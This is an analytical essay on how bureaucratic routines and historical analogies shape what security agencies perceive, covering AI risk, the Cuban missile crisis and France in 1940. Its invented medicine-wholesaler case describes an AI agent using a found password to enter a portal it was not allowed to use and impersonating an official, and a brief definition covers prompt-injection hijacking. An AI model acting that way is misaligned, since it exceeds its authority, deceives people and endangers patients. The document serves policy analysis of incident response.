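# How standard procedures and past threats shape what security agencies see in AI

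## How routines shape what a government sees

Governments respond to emergencies through standing organizations such as armies, police forces, intelligence services, health departments and cyber security centres. The people in them work largely by standard operating procedures, which are fixed routines for handling recognised types of situation. Since the 1940s, researchers who study organizations have argued that, as well as helping to carry out decisions, these routines affect which facts reach officials and how officials interpret them.

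Artificial intelligence is a new test of that argument. Companies and public bodies now give work to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to pursue a goal with little supervision of each step. Security agencies wrote most of their procedures to deal with hackers, propagandists, criminals and floods. One hypothesis is that officials therefore treat AI risk as cyberattack, disinformation or misuse, and overlook AI systems that act on their own. This hypothesis may already be out of date, because by late 2026 several governments had named autonomous action by AI as a risk. However, they left most of the work on it to cyber security institutions.

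### Why organizations need routines, and what routines cost

Hundreds of people cannot act together if each works out the problem afresh. The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared government departments to an American football team, in which each player runs his part of a rehearsed play and the quarterback only chooses the play. Often the purpose of a routine is uniformity. Munson (2013), in *The Fog of Organizations*, repeats an example from a later book by Allison and Philip Zelikow, in which an airline has failed if passengers need the pilot's name to know whether a flight is safe.

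Allison argued that an appropriate procedure produces better results on average than a fresh approach to each case, given fixed talent, time and resources. But staff who follow the procedure often handle unusual cases slowly or wrongly, so a bad result in one such case does not show that the procedure was the wrong one to have.

Practice makes a routine's drawbacks harder to see. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe a "competency trap", in which people keep using an inferior procedure because they have become good at it. They start from a regularity in aircraft production, C_n = C_1 × n^(−a), where C_n is the direct labour cost of the nth airframe and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, for illustration, each doubling of output cuts the cost by about a fifth. A procedure that staff have used 1,000 times then costs about 11 per cent of what it cost at first. A new procedure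 that starts at half the old one's original cost still looks more than four times as expensive at that point, and needs about 115 uses to draw level. The same numbers shouldn't be expected in emergency work, but an agency's comparison between a drilled routine and an untried one favours the drilled one in the same way.

### The organizational-process model

Allison's organizational-process model explains government actions as the outputs of organizations following routines. He contrasted it with a model that treats a government as a single rational decision-maker and one that treats policy as the result of bargaining among senior officials.

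The model starts with governments dividing problems among different bodies, because no single body can attend to everything. In the United States, the State Department handles diplomacy, the Defense Department military defence, and the Treasury economic affairs. Each body has authority over its own task, which gives it a good deal of freedom to choose what to attend to.

The attention of an agency's staff narrows because they see mainly the information relevant to their task, spend their careers among colleagues who share it, and win promotion by doing it well. Allison thought these pressures made the US Air Force's continual search for new manned bombers predictable.

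When a situation fits no standard type, staff look for an answer near the symptom first, and then near whatever they are already doing. They usually choose something from the organization's repertoire, the full set of routines it can carry out at a given time. Nobody can rewrite a complex, rehearsed routine during a crisis. According to Allison, Tsar Nicholas II could order only full mobilisation or none in 1914, because the Russian army had no routine for partial mobilisation. Organizations also prepare for a few standard scenarios instead of estimating how likely various futures are. The US Tactical Air Command trained for combat with enemy aircraft even while the war in Vietnam called for close support of ground troops.

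Government routines change slowly. In March 1940 General George Marshall asked for a branch to evaluate intelligence within G-2, the US Army's intelligence staff. G-2 got more people but put most of them into the counter-subversion work it was already doing. Allison argued that large changes follow only undeniable failure, when outsiders demand reform and new people replace some of the old. Starbuck (1983) argues more harshly in *Organizations as Action Generators* that organizations modify their programs in small increments that make sense to top managers, and so change too little and in the wrong ways.

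Much of this came from the study of business. Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) started from the observation that people decide with limited information and time, and so accept an option that is good enough. Simon and James March developed the idea in *Organizations* (1958), and Richard Cyert and March applied it to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, a firm starts looking for alternatives once its results fall below its target. If organizations search only when they miss a target, a new danger that no target measures won't prompt a search.

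Allison presented these claims as tendencies that hold "other things being equal", and he admitted that few behavioural studies of government organizations existed to support them. His main evidence, from the Cuban missile crisis, has since drawn criticism.

### Fighting the last war

The model explains why behaviour persists, but psychology and history better explain which past event an organization takes as its pattern. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories they already hold, and that those theories largely determine what they notice. He drew on an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the suit colours reversed. Subjects took longer to identify these cards than normal ones, and at first sometimes mistook them for normal. Once subjects had correctly recognised one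 reversed card, they recognised the others much faster.

Past events supply many of the expectations. According to Jervis, whether an event becomes the template depends on how many similar cases the decision-maker knows, how great the consequences were for his country, how deeply he was involved, how well the analogy suits his other beliefs, and whether he has an alternative to hand. Several of these factors favour recent events. Jervis therefore suggested that, while generals are said to be always ready to fight the last war, diplomats may be just as ready to avoid it. British and French leaders who believed that misunderstanding had caused the First World War tried to appease Hitler. Their successors believed that appeasement had failed, and they interpreted the actions of Russia and China with that failure in mind.

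The historian Ernest May made the case at book length in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973). Gavin (2021), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, recalls May's example of Korea. In June 1950 American policy was to avoid using US forces there, but when North Korea invaded, President Truman and his advisers dropped that policy because the attack reminded them of the 1930s. Whether a leader is judged to have "misused" history depends partly on when the judgment is made, and Gavin notes that the verdict on Korea has changed. May, writing as the United States left Vietnam, thought the error was to fight at all, whereas recent scholarship faults Washington for having earlier reduced its troops there to a token presence.

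Jervis did not consider the habit irrational, because facts mean little without a theory to interpret them. An official who revised his views every time a report contradicted them would be as badly off as one who never revised them.

Routines and remembered events reinforce each other. Levitt and March observe that a routine preserves the lesson of an experience while the experience itself drops out of sight, so that newcomers inherit a procedure without knowing what it was for. The combined result is precedent-bound threat perception: officials classify a new danger as a case of a familiar one because their categories and procedures were built for the familiar one. (Lynn Eden's "organizational frame", an organization's shared way of defining problems and what counts as a solution, is a close relative.)

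### Not noticing, misnaming, and having no answer

Accounts of official failure often run together three different things, and each calls for a different remedy.

Sometimes nobody recognizes a signal as a signal. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande saw that a star had apparently moved between two observations. Because this seemed unreasonable, he crossed out the first reading, put a question mark beside the second and missed discovering the planet Neptune. Jervis distinguishes degrees of this failure. People may lack the concept altogether, know it but doubt that it describes anything real, or accept it as real but doubt that it applies now. The last describes British leaders in the 1930s, who knew that a Napoleon was possible but did not think Hitler was one.

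A signal can also get through and be misclassified. On November 27, 1941, Washington told General Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. Short, whose command regarded sabotage as the main danger, took the phrase to mean sabotage.

In the Philippines a few days later, American forces had nine hours' warning of the Japanese air attack, but it succeeded anyway. Allison, following the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, attributes this to a defence that had "no capacity for responding to warning". General MacArthur had ordered the heavy bombers to a safer field after the November warning, but the Army kept reinforcing the island because that was what it knew how to do. Better intelligence, or better categories for classifying it, would have changed little here.

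### Kinds of AI risk

Whether an agency has misclassified an AI incident depends on what the right class would have been. Four terms cover most of the ground.

Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately using an AI system to do it. It includes hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent then acts against its own user's wishes. An accidental malfunction is a failure at the task, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer. Autonomous action is a consequential action that an AI system takes without being told to by its operator or an attacker, and it can happen even when the system is working very well.

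Loss of control is the most serious of the four, and its definition is the least settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review published in February 2026, reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes these from present-day cases of unwanted behaviour. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define the term more loosely, as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control as well as those where systems undermine it. US officials have their own definition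 of a control incident. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no definition that policymakers could act on, either in AI research or in defence, aviation and nuclear safety. It instead proposes degrees, ranging from deviation to bounded loss of control and then strict loss of control.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) prescribes measures such as circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, for example after long overdependence on AI, and escalating measures when a system intentionally works against human control. An official who mislabels an incident under such a plan will therefore choose the wrong response.

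From here on, this report uses "loss of control" in its strict sense. If an agent takes a single unauthorised action but its operator can still switch it off, that counts only as autonomous action.

### One report, four desks

In an invented case, a medicine wholesaler uses an AI agent to schedule deliveries and tells it to clear a backlog by Friday. The agent has no permission to change priorities in a regional health authority's ordering portal. It finds an employee's password in a shared folder, logs in and moves the wholesaler's orders to the front of the queue. It also sends three pharmacies a confirmation in the name of the authority's duty officer. Two hospitals run short of insulin for a day. Nobody had asked the agent to do any of this or tampered with it. The health authority sends the same one-page report to four government desks.

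| Desk | What its form asks | Cause the form assumes | What the officer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Which system did the intruder enter, and through what weakness? Which known group works this way? | A hostile outsider | Stolen password; account disabled |
| Disinformation | What was the message, and who was the audience? Which foreign state gains? | A human campaign | Three private messages; below threshold, closed |
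| Police | Who is the suspect? What did the suspect intend? | A person with a motive | Password's owner to be interviewed |
| Civil emergency | Where is the shortage? How many people does it affect, and for how long? | A natural hazard or a breakdown | IT failure; insulin rerouted |

Each officer has filled in the form competently, but no form has a field for what goal the agent had, whether it is still running, who can stop it, or whether other firms run the same agent with similar instructions. The disinformation desk noticed nothing, while the cyber and police desks noticed the event but misclassified it. Suppose the civil emergency officer is more curious than the rest and writes in the margin that an AI system did this unprompted. She has classified the event correctly, but she still has no contingency plan (a plan written in advance that says who does what in a named kind of emergency)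 and no lead agency (a body assigned in advance to direct the response) to call, so she will probably forward the form to the cyber desk.

Some experimental evidence supports this. DeWitt Dearborn and Simon gave executives from sales, accounting and production the same business data and asked what would be best for the company as a whole. According to Jervis's summary, the answers heavily reflected the executives' own departments. *The selective perception of managers revisited*, a 1997 replication by Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, qualifies this result. It found that managers perceived more broadly when the researchers encouraged them to identify more problems. This suggests that the wording of the form, which is easy to change, affects what people notice.

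A wrong label can also lead to a useful response. When the cyber desk disables the password, it locks the agent out even if it has misidentified who or what was using it. An incident response playbook, the step-by-step procedure for detecting, containing, recovering from and reporting an incident, may work fairly well on an intruder its writers never imagined. The misclassification does harm only if the agent has another way in, or if the same behaviour is happening at other firms while the police interview an employee. Somani and colleagues similarly consider conventional defences such as firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so even an alert officer would not know when to escalate.

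Senior officials receive an event as the desks below them have interpreted it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council recommended a response to a "robot insurgency". A real committee would depend on what the desks had sent up to it and how they had labelled it.

### Testing the explanation

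Because routine is easy to blame, four questions help test that explanation: what the routine was built for, what signal arrived, how staff classified it, and whether another explanation accounts for the result equally well. These questions apply equally to a missile crisis in 1962 and an AI incident in 2026.

The last question matters most. *Class on Allison*, a set of MIT course notes, points out that any outcome could come from a rational agent with suitable goals and beliefs, or from a bargain among several agents, so "nothing forces an organizational explanation". Four rival explanations need checking each time.

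An agency may miss a danger because it lacks information. Facts that look like clear signals afterwards are often indistinguishable from noise beforehand. If people with different procedures would have missed the danger given the same facts, the agency's routines explain little of the failure.

*Leaders' choices.* Ministers or generals may have understood the danger and decided to accept it. Minutes and orders can sometimes show this.

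*Bureaucratic interests.* Officials may favour the reading that protects their budget or role. Jervis suspected this of the CIA, whose view of world politics maximised the importance of espionage. Of the rival explanations, this is the hardest to separate from routine, because Allison's model already counts budgets and staff numbers among the things an organization protects. The informative cases are those in which habit and self-interest favour different readings.

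An agency has limited attention, so it may have been right to prepare for the likelier of two dangers even though the other one happened.

The 1941 Philippines case meets this test fairly well. The warning had come and the commander had ordered the bombers moved, so neither missing information nor a leader's decision to leave them exposed explains why they had not been moved. Reasonable prioritisation is harder to rule out, since reinforcing the island was a defensible use of the Army's time.

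Even a case that passes does not show how often routines mislead. Historians write about the fall of France or the morning of September 11, 2001 because something went badly wrong, while the same procedures' uneventful successes are seldom recorded. A few famous failures can show how a routine misdirects people, but to estimate how often it does so, someone would have to count the reports that the same desk, using the same form, got right. Jervis described a related mistake, which is judging a method by its result. Churchill fitted each Nazi move into his existing beliefs much as Chamberlain did, but Churchill's beliefs happened to be correct.

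## The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

Allison built the organizational-process model on a crisis that ended peacefully, which makes it a useful contrast to cases that historians remember for a disaster. In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. On October 14 the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites near San Cristóbal in western Cuba. President Kennedy called together a group of advisers known as the ExCom, who spent a week discussing the response and soon narrowed it to an air strike or a naval blockade. On October 22 Kennedy announced a blockade, which he called a "quarantine", on offensive weapons bound for Cuba. On October 27 a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over the island and killed its pilot. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade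 Cuba, and privately to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Allison told this story in a RAND Corporation paper (1968), an article in the *American Political Science Review* (1969) and the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). He offered his accounts of the crisis to generate hypotheses rather than to test them. The book nevertheless dominated writing on the crisis in the 1970s, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of that writing. For the second edition, Allison and Zelikow (1999) had Soviet files, declassified American papers and transcripts of Kennedy's secretly recorded meetings. They rewrote most of the text but kept its structure.

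The organizational evidence comes from four episodes. In each, a government acting as a single rational decision-maker would be expected to behave differently from a set of organizations following their routines.

| Episode | One rational decision-maker | Organizations following routines |
|---|---|---|
| Building the missile sites | Hides the sites as carefully as the shipments | Crews build and cover the sites as they do at home |
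| Finding the missiles | Photographs western Cuba as soon as there is good reason for suspicion | Reports travel at their usual pace, and agencies argue over whose job the flight is |
| Planning an air strike | Obtains an accurate estimate for the strike the President has in mind | The Air Force offers the large attack it has already planned |
| Running the blockade | Stops ships where and when it suits the bargaining with Moscow | The Navy runs a blockade by its own manual |

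### The Soviet missile sites

Soviet officers hid the missiles well on the way to Cuba. Viktor Yesin, then a lieutenant in a missile regiment, learned his destination only when his freighter was out in the Atlantic. On the island, though, the crews laid out their equipment in the same pattern as at home and covered it badly. CIA analysts identified the equipment by comparing the new photographs with ones U-2 pilots had taken over the Soviet Union. Allison argued that the crews were following a routine.

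Yesin's (2013) later account in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* supports only part of this. The units did misapply a routine when they brought their standard camouflage nets, which suited Russia's conifer forests but had to be used in Cuban groves where the palms stood 10 to 20 metres apart. But the layout had a technical cause, because the crews had to place the equipment in a straight line to raise a missile upright on its pad. The CIA analysts recognised this line, and even a perfectly rational planner would have had to use it.

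Soviet leaders' own decisions caused many of the remaining problems. They set an unrealistic deadline of November 1, so the crews worked 16 to 18 hours a day in heavy rain, without enough digging equipment. Because the leaders put secrecy first, only a very small circle of General Staff officers planned the operation. None of them was a missile specialist, and they assumed that the standard nets would be enough. Yesin blames planners from outside the Strategic Missile Forces, and he later became that service's chief of staff, which is a reason for some caution about his account. But if he is right, the routine went uncorrected because the leadership had excluded the people most likely to notice the problem.

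### The U-2 flight

On September 19, almost four weeks before the missiles were discovered, the heads of the American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Allison traced which information had reached them and which had not.

Shipping analysts had noticed two Soviet lumber ships with unusually large hatches riding high in the water, and had correctly inferred that the cargo was bulky and light. But they knew that the Soviet Union was short of ships, so they saw no significance in the use of lumber carriers. They misclassified an accurate observation because a familiar explanation seemed to account for it.

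Other evidence was still on its way. A CIA agent saw the rear of a strategic missile on September 12, but such reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, and this one arrived two days after the meeting. Refugees' reports took about two weeks to process in Florida. Staff there had reason to be sceptical, since the CIA's file of reported missile sightings for 1959, before any Soviet arms had reached Cuba, was five inches thick. Allison considered the September estimate reasonable on the information available. Missing information therefore explains the error, though procedures determined when the information arrived. Faster procedures would have had drawbacks, including more danger to the agents.

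The gap in photography is harder to judge. No U-2 crossed western Cuba between September 5 and October 14. After Chinese forces shot down a U-2 on loan to Taiwan on September 9, the committee that approved American flights kept them away from the western end of the island, where Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were nearly ready. Suspicion still grew during the gap, and Colonel Wright of the CIA noticed that the anti-aircraft sites photographed on September 5 formed a trapezoid, like those guarding strategic missiles in the Soviet Union. On October 4 the committee decided on a flight over the west, which succeeded ten days later. In the meantime, the State Department pressed for a less risky option, and the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilot should fly.

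Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, disputed most of this reading. He attributed only five of the ten days to the quarrel between agencies, and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. He thought the September restriction made sense for the country as a whole, because losing another U-2 might have forced Washington to give up the flights. Kennedy had a say in the October decision.

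Krasner has the stronger argument. Allison believed the date of the discovery helped determine the choice of a blockade, since a much later discovery would have come after the missile shipments were complete. But Krasner pointed out that there were already missiles on the island, and the blockade could not remove them. It could only signal that Kennedy was serious, and he could have sent that signal later too. A quarrel over who flies is also evidence of bureaucratic interest more than of routine.

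### The air strike option

Most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first favoured a "surgical" air strike, meaning a quick attack on the missiles alone. The Air Force responded with a plan for as many as 500 sorties, or individual flights, which bewildered the civilians. Its targets included storage depots, airports and, in deference to the Navy, the Cuban artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. Air Force planners had drawn on existing contingency plans for dealing with Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader.

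On October 21 Kennedy asked again about a limited strike. General Walter Sweeney, head of the Tactical Air Command, said he could guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness. According to Allison, nobody in the Air Force had studied the limited strike in detail. The estimators had ruled it out because they classed the missiles as "mobile", and a mobile target might be gone before the bombers arrived. The following week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days. The limited strike then became an option, but the blockade was already in force.

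The organizational explanation fits this episode well. The leaders asked for an estimate of one thing and received an estimate of another, and no one checked because of a label in a filing system. But Krasner doubted that a better estimate would have changed the decision. Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds, and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had initially favoured diplomacy. The President did not want to launch a surprise attack like the one on Pearl Harbor. He also had reason to distrust optimistic military estimates after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and he could still bomb if the blockade failed.

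Sweeney's caution also looks more justified now than it did in 1968. According to Yesin, American intelligence had found only five of the six missile units in Cuba by October 27. In a foreword to Yesin's paper, Andrei Kokoshin and Allison himself acknowledge that the Soviet forces could have fired from the undiscovered site after an American air strike. So the Air Force was right not to promise complete success, even though its estimators had reached that answer through a faulty classification.

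### The naval blockade

Kennedy wanted the blockade to move slowly enough to give Khrushchev time to think. But Admiral George Anderson, the Chief of Naval Operations, had a procedure in which a warship would signal an approaching vessel to stop, then fire across its bow, then fire into its rudder to cripple the vessel without sinking it.

On October 23 the British ambassador suggested intercepting ships nearer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. By most accounts Kennedy agreed at once and overrode the Navy's protests. Allison suspected that the Navy never moved its ships. An American destroyer began trailing the freighter *Marcula* at about 10:30 p.m. on October 25, and its sailors boarded the freighter the next morning. Working back from where the boarding took place, Allison calculated that the destroyer must have been on the Navy's original line, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba.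 He inferred that Kennedy, unable to shift the line, had let one or more Soviet ships pass through it.

Allison admitted that his charge that the Navy disobeyed the President was somewhat speculative, and Krasner's account weakens it further. Krasner accepted the story but described the order as one to bring the line in from 800 miles to 500. If that was the order, a destroyer on a 500-mile line was where the President wanted it. The two versions cannot both be right, and a calculation from one ship's position is not enough evidence to show that the Navy disobeyed him.

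Allison's other naval story is more about what the Navy knew than whether it obeyed. McNamara went to the Navy's command centre and asked what Anderson would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Anderson waved the manual of naval regulations at him and shouted, "It's all in there." McNamara wanted to know what would happen in this case, and whether the Navy had Russian speakers on board its ships.

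Krasner partly accepted Allison's account of the blockade. He listed several times when Kennedy had imposed his will. Kennedy let the first Soviet ship through, had a spy ship moved further from the coast, and vetoed an attack on an anti-aircraft base after the loss of the U-2 on October 27. But the Navy was also using the blockade to practise anti-submarine warfare, and was forcing Soviet submarines to surface before the President and his advisers knew there had been any contact. Another U-2 strayed over Siberia. Krasner concluded that the risks were greater than Kennedy knew, and that Allison was more convincing on how the government carried out its policy than on how it chose one.

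### Objections to the model

Krasner's main objection was that voters can hold a president to account only if he controls what the government does. If routines constrain every president equally, there is little point in replacing one with another. He argued that presidents in fact choose the heads of departments, decide whom to listen to and influence budgets, so even the limits they work within partly reflect their own values. In October 1962 Kennedy himself made the most important choice, which was to reject both diplomacy and doing nothing, and another president might have chosen differently. Krasner added that a theory of small adjustments to existing routines could not account for sharp changes of policy such as President Nixon's visit to China.

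Much of this applies to Allison's other model, in which policy comes from bargaining among officials. The point about democracy does not show that either model is false. A president can be responsible for failing to ask a question even if a routine explains why nobody volunteered the answer. Krasner accepted that in a crisis a president may have to take the options his agencies offer, even if he could have improved them with more time.

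Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, attacked the logic instead. Allison had proposed that the best forecast of what an organization will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. They showed that this does not follow from the use of simple rules. Suppose each decision depends only on the last one, according to the rule

x_(n+1) = k × x_n × (1 − x_n)

With k = 3.7 and a starting value of 0.4, the next five values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and the series never settles down. Someone who saw only the numbers would probably think they were random, although the rule never changes. A disaster relief agency may likewise follow a fixed drill and still be unpredictable from week to week, because the disasters it responds to vary unpredictably. Allison used chess as an image of constraint, but its six kinds of piece allow more possible games than anyone could ever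 play.

Bendor and Hammond also argued that an organization can do better than its members. When the US Navy was developing the Polaris missile, it set several teams to work separately on the same component. If n teams each have a probability p of success, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Four teams with an even chance each would give the Navy about a 94 per cent chance of getting its component. Organizations looked clumsy in Allison's work because he compared them with a perfectly rational decision-maker, but they look much better when compared with a real person working alone. The United States could hardly have photographed or blockaded Cuba without routines.

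Bendor and Hammond's third criticism, that the model's assumptions are unclear, matters most for anyone who wants to test it. In some passages Allison's agencies merely have trouble coordinating, while in others they have conflicting goals and fight over territory, as they do in his bargaining model. The argument between the CIA and the Air Force can therefore count as evidence for both models. Allison's rational model was also too simple, because it left out uncertainty and the opponent's countermoves. Bendor and Hammond sketched a game in which Washington wants to inspect closely only if Moscow is installing missiles, and Moscow wants to install them only if inspection is lax. Neither side has a fixed best choice, so each does best by being unpredictable. Patchy surveillance of Cuba therefore does not by itself show that the agencies were following a routine.

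These objections are theoretical, and Bendor and Hammond mostly left the historical evidence aside. A routine can still cause an action that nobody could have predicted from it. But an investigator has to find the routine in a manual or an order, and cannot infer it from an agency's slowness.

In the same year, the political scientist David Welch questioned on empirical grounds whether routines constrain leaders as tightly as the model implies. The Cuban record partly supports his doubts, since Kennedy repeatedly interfered in matters that presidents normally leave to the armed forces.

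### Replies and new evidence

In 1999, Allison and Zelikow wrote that new evidence had shown some explanations in the original book to be incorrect and others insufficient, and that some early criticisms had held up. They still considered the basic structure sound. The revised model, now called "organizational behavior", gives more attention to how organizations first expand what a government can do and then constrain it, which partly answers Bendor and Hammond's complaint. The historian Barton Bernstein (2000) reviewed the new edition in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, and argued that the book neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the conceptual problems of the first edition.

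Some of the early accounts contain factual errors. In August 1962, before the crisis, Kennedy issued a directive that only asked what could be done to get the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey. Allison, like others, wrote in 1968 that Kennedy had ordered them out, a claim often used as an example of officials ignoring a president. Records that came out later also show that by October 24 Khrushchev had already ordered ships to turn back, and that they were hundreds of miles from the blockade. Allison had described them stopping as they approached it that day.

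Information from Moscow that Garthoff reported in *Cuban Missile Crisis* also significantly changed parts of the American understanding of Soviet decisions. In his 1971 book, Allison favoured the view that Khrushchev wanted to correct the nuclear balance, and treated the defence of Cuba as at most a side effect. Yesin considers the defence of Cuba the main motive. The dispute remains open, but it illustrates Allison and Zelikow's warning, drawn from the organizational model, that the details of a military build-up are a poor guide to a government's intentions because many of them come from the habits of the units that carry it out.

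### What survives

The Cuban evidence suggests that routines affected what Kennedy knew, when he knew it and which options looked ready to use. Leaders can often overrule a routine, but only if they know it exists. The evidence does not show that routines determined Kennedy's decision. His values and his fear of escalation explain the blockade at least as well, and he could have chosen it even with a perfect estimate of the air strike.

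The best illustration comes from the tapes, which Allison did not have when he built the model. The United States had 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey, with their warheads under American control. On October 21 Kennedy ordered a special instruction telling the commanders there not to fire without a direct order from him, even if attacked. The next morning he learned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected and that nobody had sent it. The Chiefs thought their standing instructions already covered the point. Then Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, mentioned that NATO's procedures called for immediate execution of "EDP" in such circumstances. When Kennedy asked what EDP was, Nitze told him it was the European Defense Plan, "which is nuclear war". Kennedy insisted on his instruction, and it went out about an hour later.

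On the same day, American commanders put nuclear-armed fighter-bombers in Turkey and elsewhere in Europe on a different alert, ready to take off within 15 minutes. General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, had tried to avoid alarming Moscow, but the head of the US Air Force in Europe raised his aircraft's readiness, as his superiors in Washington wanted. The fighter-bombers posed the same risk of escalation as the Jupiters, but nobody at the White House meeting mentioned the aircraft, and Kennedy's instruction did not cover them.

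## The French army before 1940

Kennedy had a week in October 1962 to question his officers' plans, but French commanders had only a few days in May 1940. Germany attacked in the west on May 10, and its troops crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on May 13. German tanks reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the best French and British divisions in Belgium. France signed an armistice on June 22. The defeat became the standard example of an army preparing for the last war. According to an article in American Heritage, the French military historian Colonel A. Goutard blamed it on soldiers who had learned only a few outdated tactics from the First World War.

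### From 1918 to the methodical battle

About 1.3 million French soldiers died in the First World War, many of them in 1914, when infantry attacked across open ground into machine-gun and artillery fire. In the attacks that won the war in 1918, staff officers planned each operation in detail, massed artillery bombarded the enemy first, and the infantry stopped before it advanced beyond the range of its guns. French officers concluded, with good evidence, that firepower decided battles and that improvisation wasted lives.

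Between the wars, the French army turned these conclusions into a doctrine called the "methodical battle". According to Weapons and Warfare, infantry would attack in short bounds behind heavy tanks and massed artillery, and only when success was close to certain. Every unit followed a timetable set by its superiors. The doctrine allowed for attack but put more weight on defence, according to Small Wars Journal. Because battles would develop slowly, commanders could rely on field telephones and couriers, and the army spent only 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939.

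*France in the Age of Total War* (Porch, 2022) describes a French artillery system in which units telephoned their requests to a central fire control post, where officers assigned guns to the most urgent targets. This suited a static front, where gunners had time to survey the ground and locate enemy batteries. In 1940 a battery might be 10 kilometres from its post, on a telephone line that shells kept cutting. On May 31, near Dunkirk, Captain Paul Gail saw German infantry crossing a canal in boats two kilometres away. His own guns lacked the range, so he asked for heavier ones. They opened fire the next day, long after the Germans had moved on.

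In January 1930, France voted the money for the Maginot Line, a belt of forts along the German frontier from Switzerland to Luxembourg. In peacetime the French army was mostly a training organization, and it needed time to call up its reservists. Doughty (1974), in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, explains that the forts were meant to provide that time. They also freed the best divisions to meet the Germans in Belgium, away from French soil. The Line did this limited job, since the main German attack went around it. The weak point was the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills at the Line's northern end. French generals thought a modern army could hardly get through it, and they left some of their weakest troops to guard the river behind it.

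### Tanks, Poland and the Ardennes

The two sides had about equal numbers of tanks, according to Doughty, so France did not lose for lack of them. The Germans concentrated theirs in ten armoured divisions, while the French spread three armoured divisions, three mechanized divisions and 27 separate battalions among eight armies. Each branch of the French army had ordered tanks for its own purposes. The infantry's Renault R35, the most common model, was essentially an improved First World War tank with a weak gun. The much more powerful Char B1bis could run for five hours at most before refuelling. According to Porch, French tanks had no radio, or had one that was too weak or could only receive.

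The German conquest of Poland in September 1939 showed the French what massed tanks and aircraft could do, eight months before Germany attacked France. In response, the army finally began to form two heavy armoured divisions that its senior council had approved in December 1938. But French staff officers treated much of the evidence as specific to Poland, which had a long, open frontier, few fortifications and an army that had not finished mobilizing. They expected a continuous, well-armed front in the west to hold.

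Part of that reasoning was sound, because Poland was easier to invade. But the army did little to find out what would happen if such an attack broke a French front. The new armoured divisions had to fight by the rules of the methodical battle and had hardly any time to train. The high command also imposed radio silence through the winter to hide its order of battle from the Germans. This annoyed the British, who could not fully test their own communications.

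When Germany attacked, General Maurice Gamelin, the commander-in-chief, sent his best troops north into Belgium and towards the Dutch town of Breda. The German armoured divisions came through the Ardennes instead and met General Corap's Ninth Army, made up largely of older reservists and barely trained recruits. Gamelin had no strategic reserve left because he had sent it to Belgium too.

French commanders then set about rebuilding a continuous front, as they had trained to do. On May 14, south of Sedan, General Flavigny called off a counter-attack and spread the 3rd Armoured Division's tanks out in small groups to block the roads. Officers at the front waited for new orders, but Gamelin had no radio link to them.

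### Doctrine, power, culture or bad luck

Historians and political scientists disagree about why the army was like this and how much it mattered. Doughty attributes it to doctrine; according to History of War's review of his 1985 book, *The Seeds of Disaster*, the French assumed that any future war would resemble the later stages of the First World War. His 1974 article adds a political reason: many French republicans trusted only an army of citizen-soldiers and associated armoured divisions with professional soldiers and wars of aggression. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed an armoured force of 100,000 professionals. Politicians argued about the professional soldiers and never properly considered the tanks.

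In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen tests two theories on France, Britain and Germany. Organization theory predicts that armed forces will prefer offensive doctrines, which bring them money, prestige and independence. Balance-of-power theory predicts that, as threats grow, civilians will step in to make doctrine serve the state's needs. Posen argues that France was weaker than Germany and needed British help, so it adopted a defensive doctrine to avoid looking like the aggressor.

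Elizabeth Kier, in a chapter of Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996), argues that the German threat doesn't explain when France adopted a defensive doctrine. French war plans were offensive until 1929 and became defensive before Hitler had taken power or Germany had begun to rearm. France was also willing to annoy Britain, as when it occupied the Ruhr in 1923. The army didn't behave as if it were trying to maximize its budget either. In 1936 Gamelin asked for nine billion francs, and the government added five billion more. Civilian intervention could also backfire. After de Gaulle sought help from the politician Paul Reynaud, the high command took him off the promotion list.

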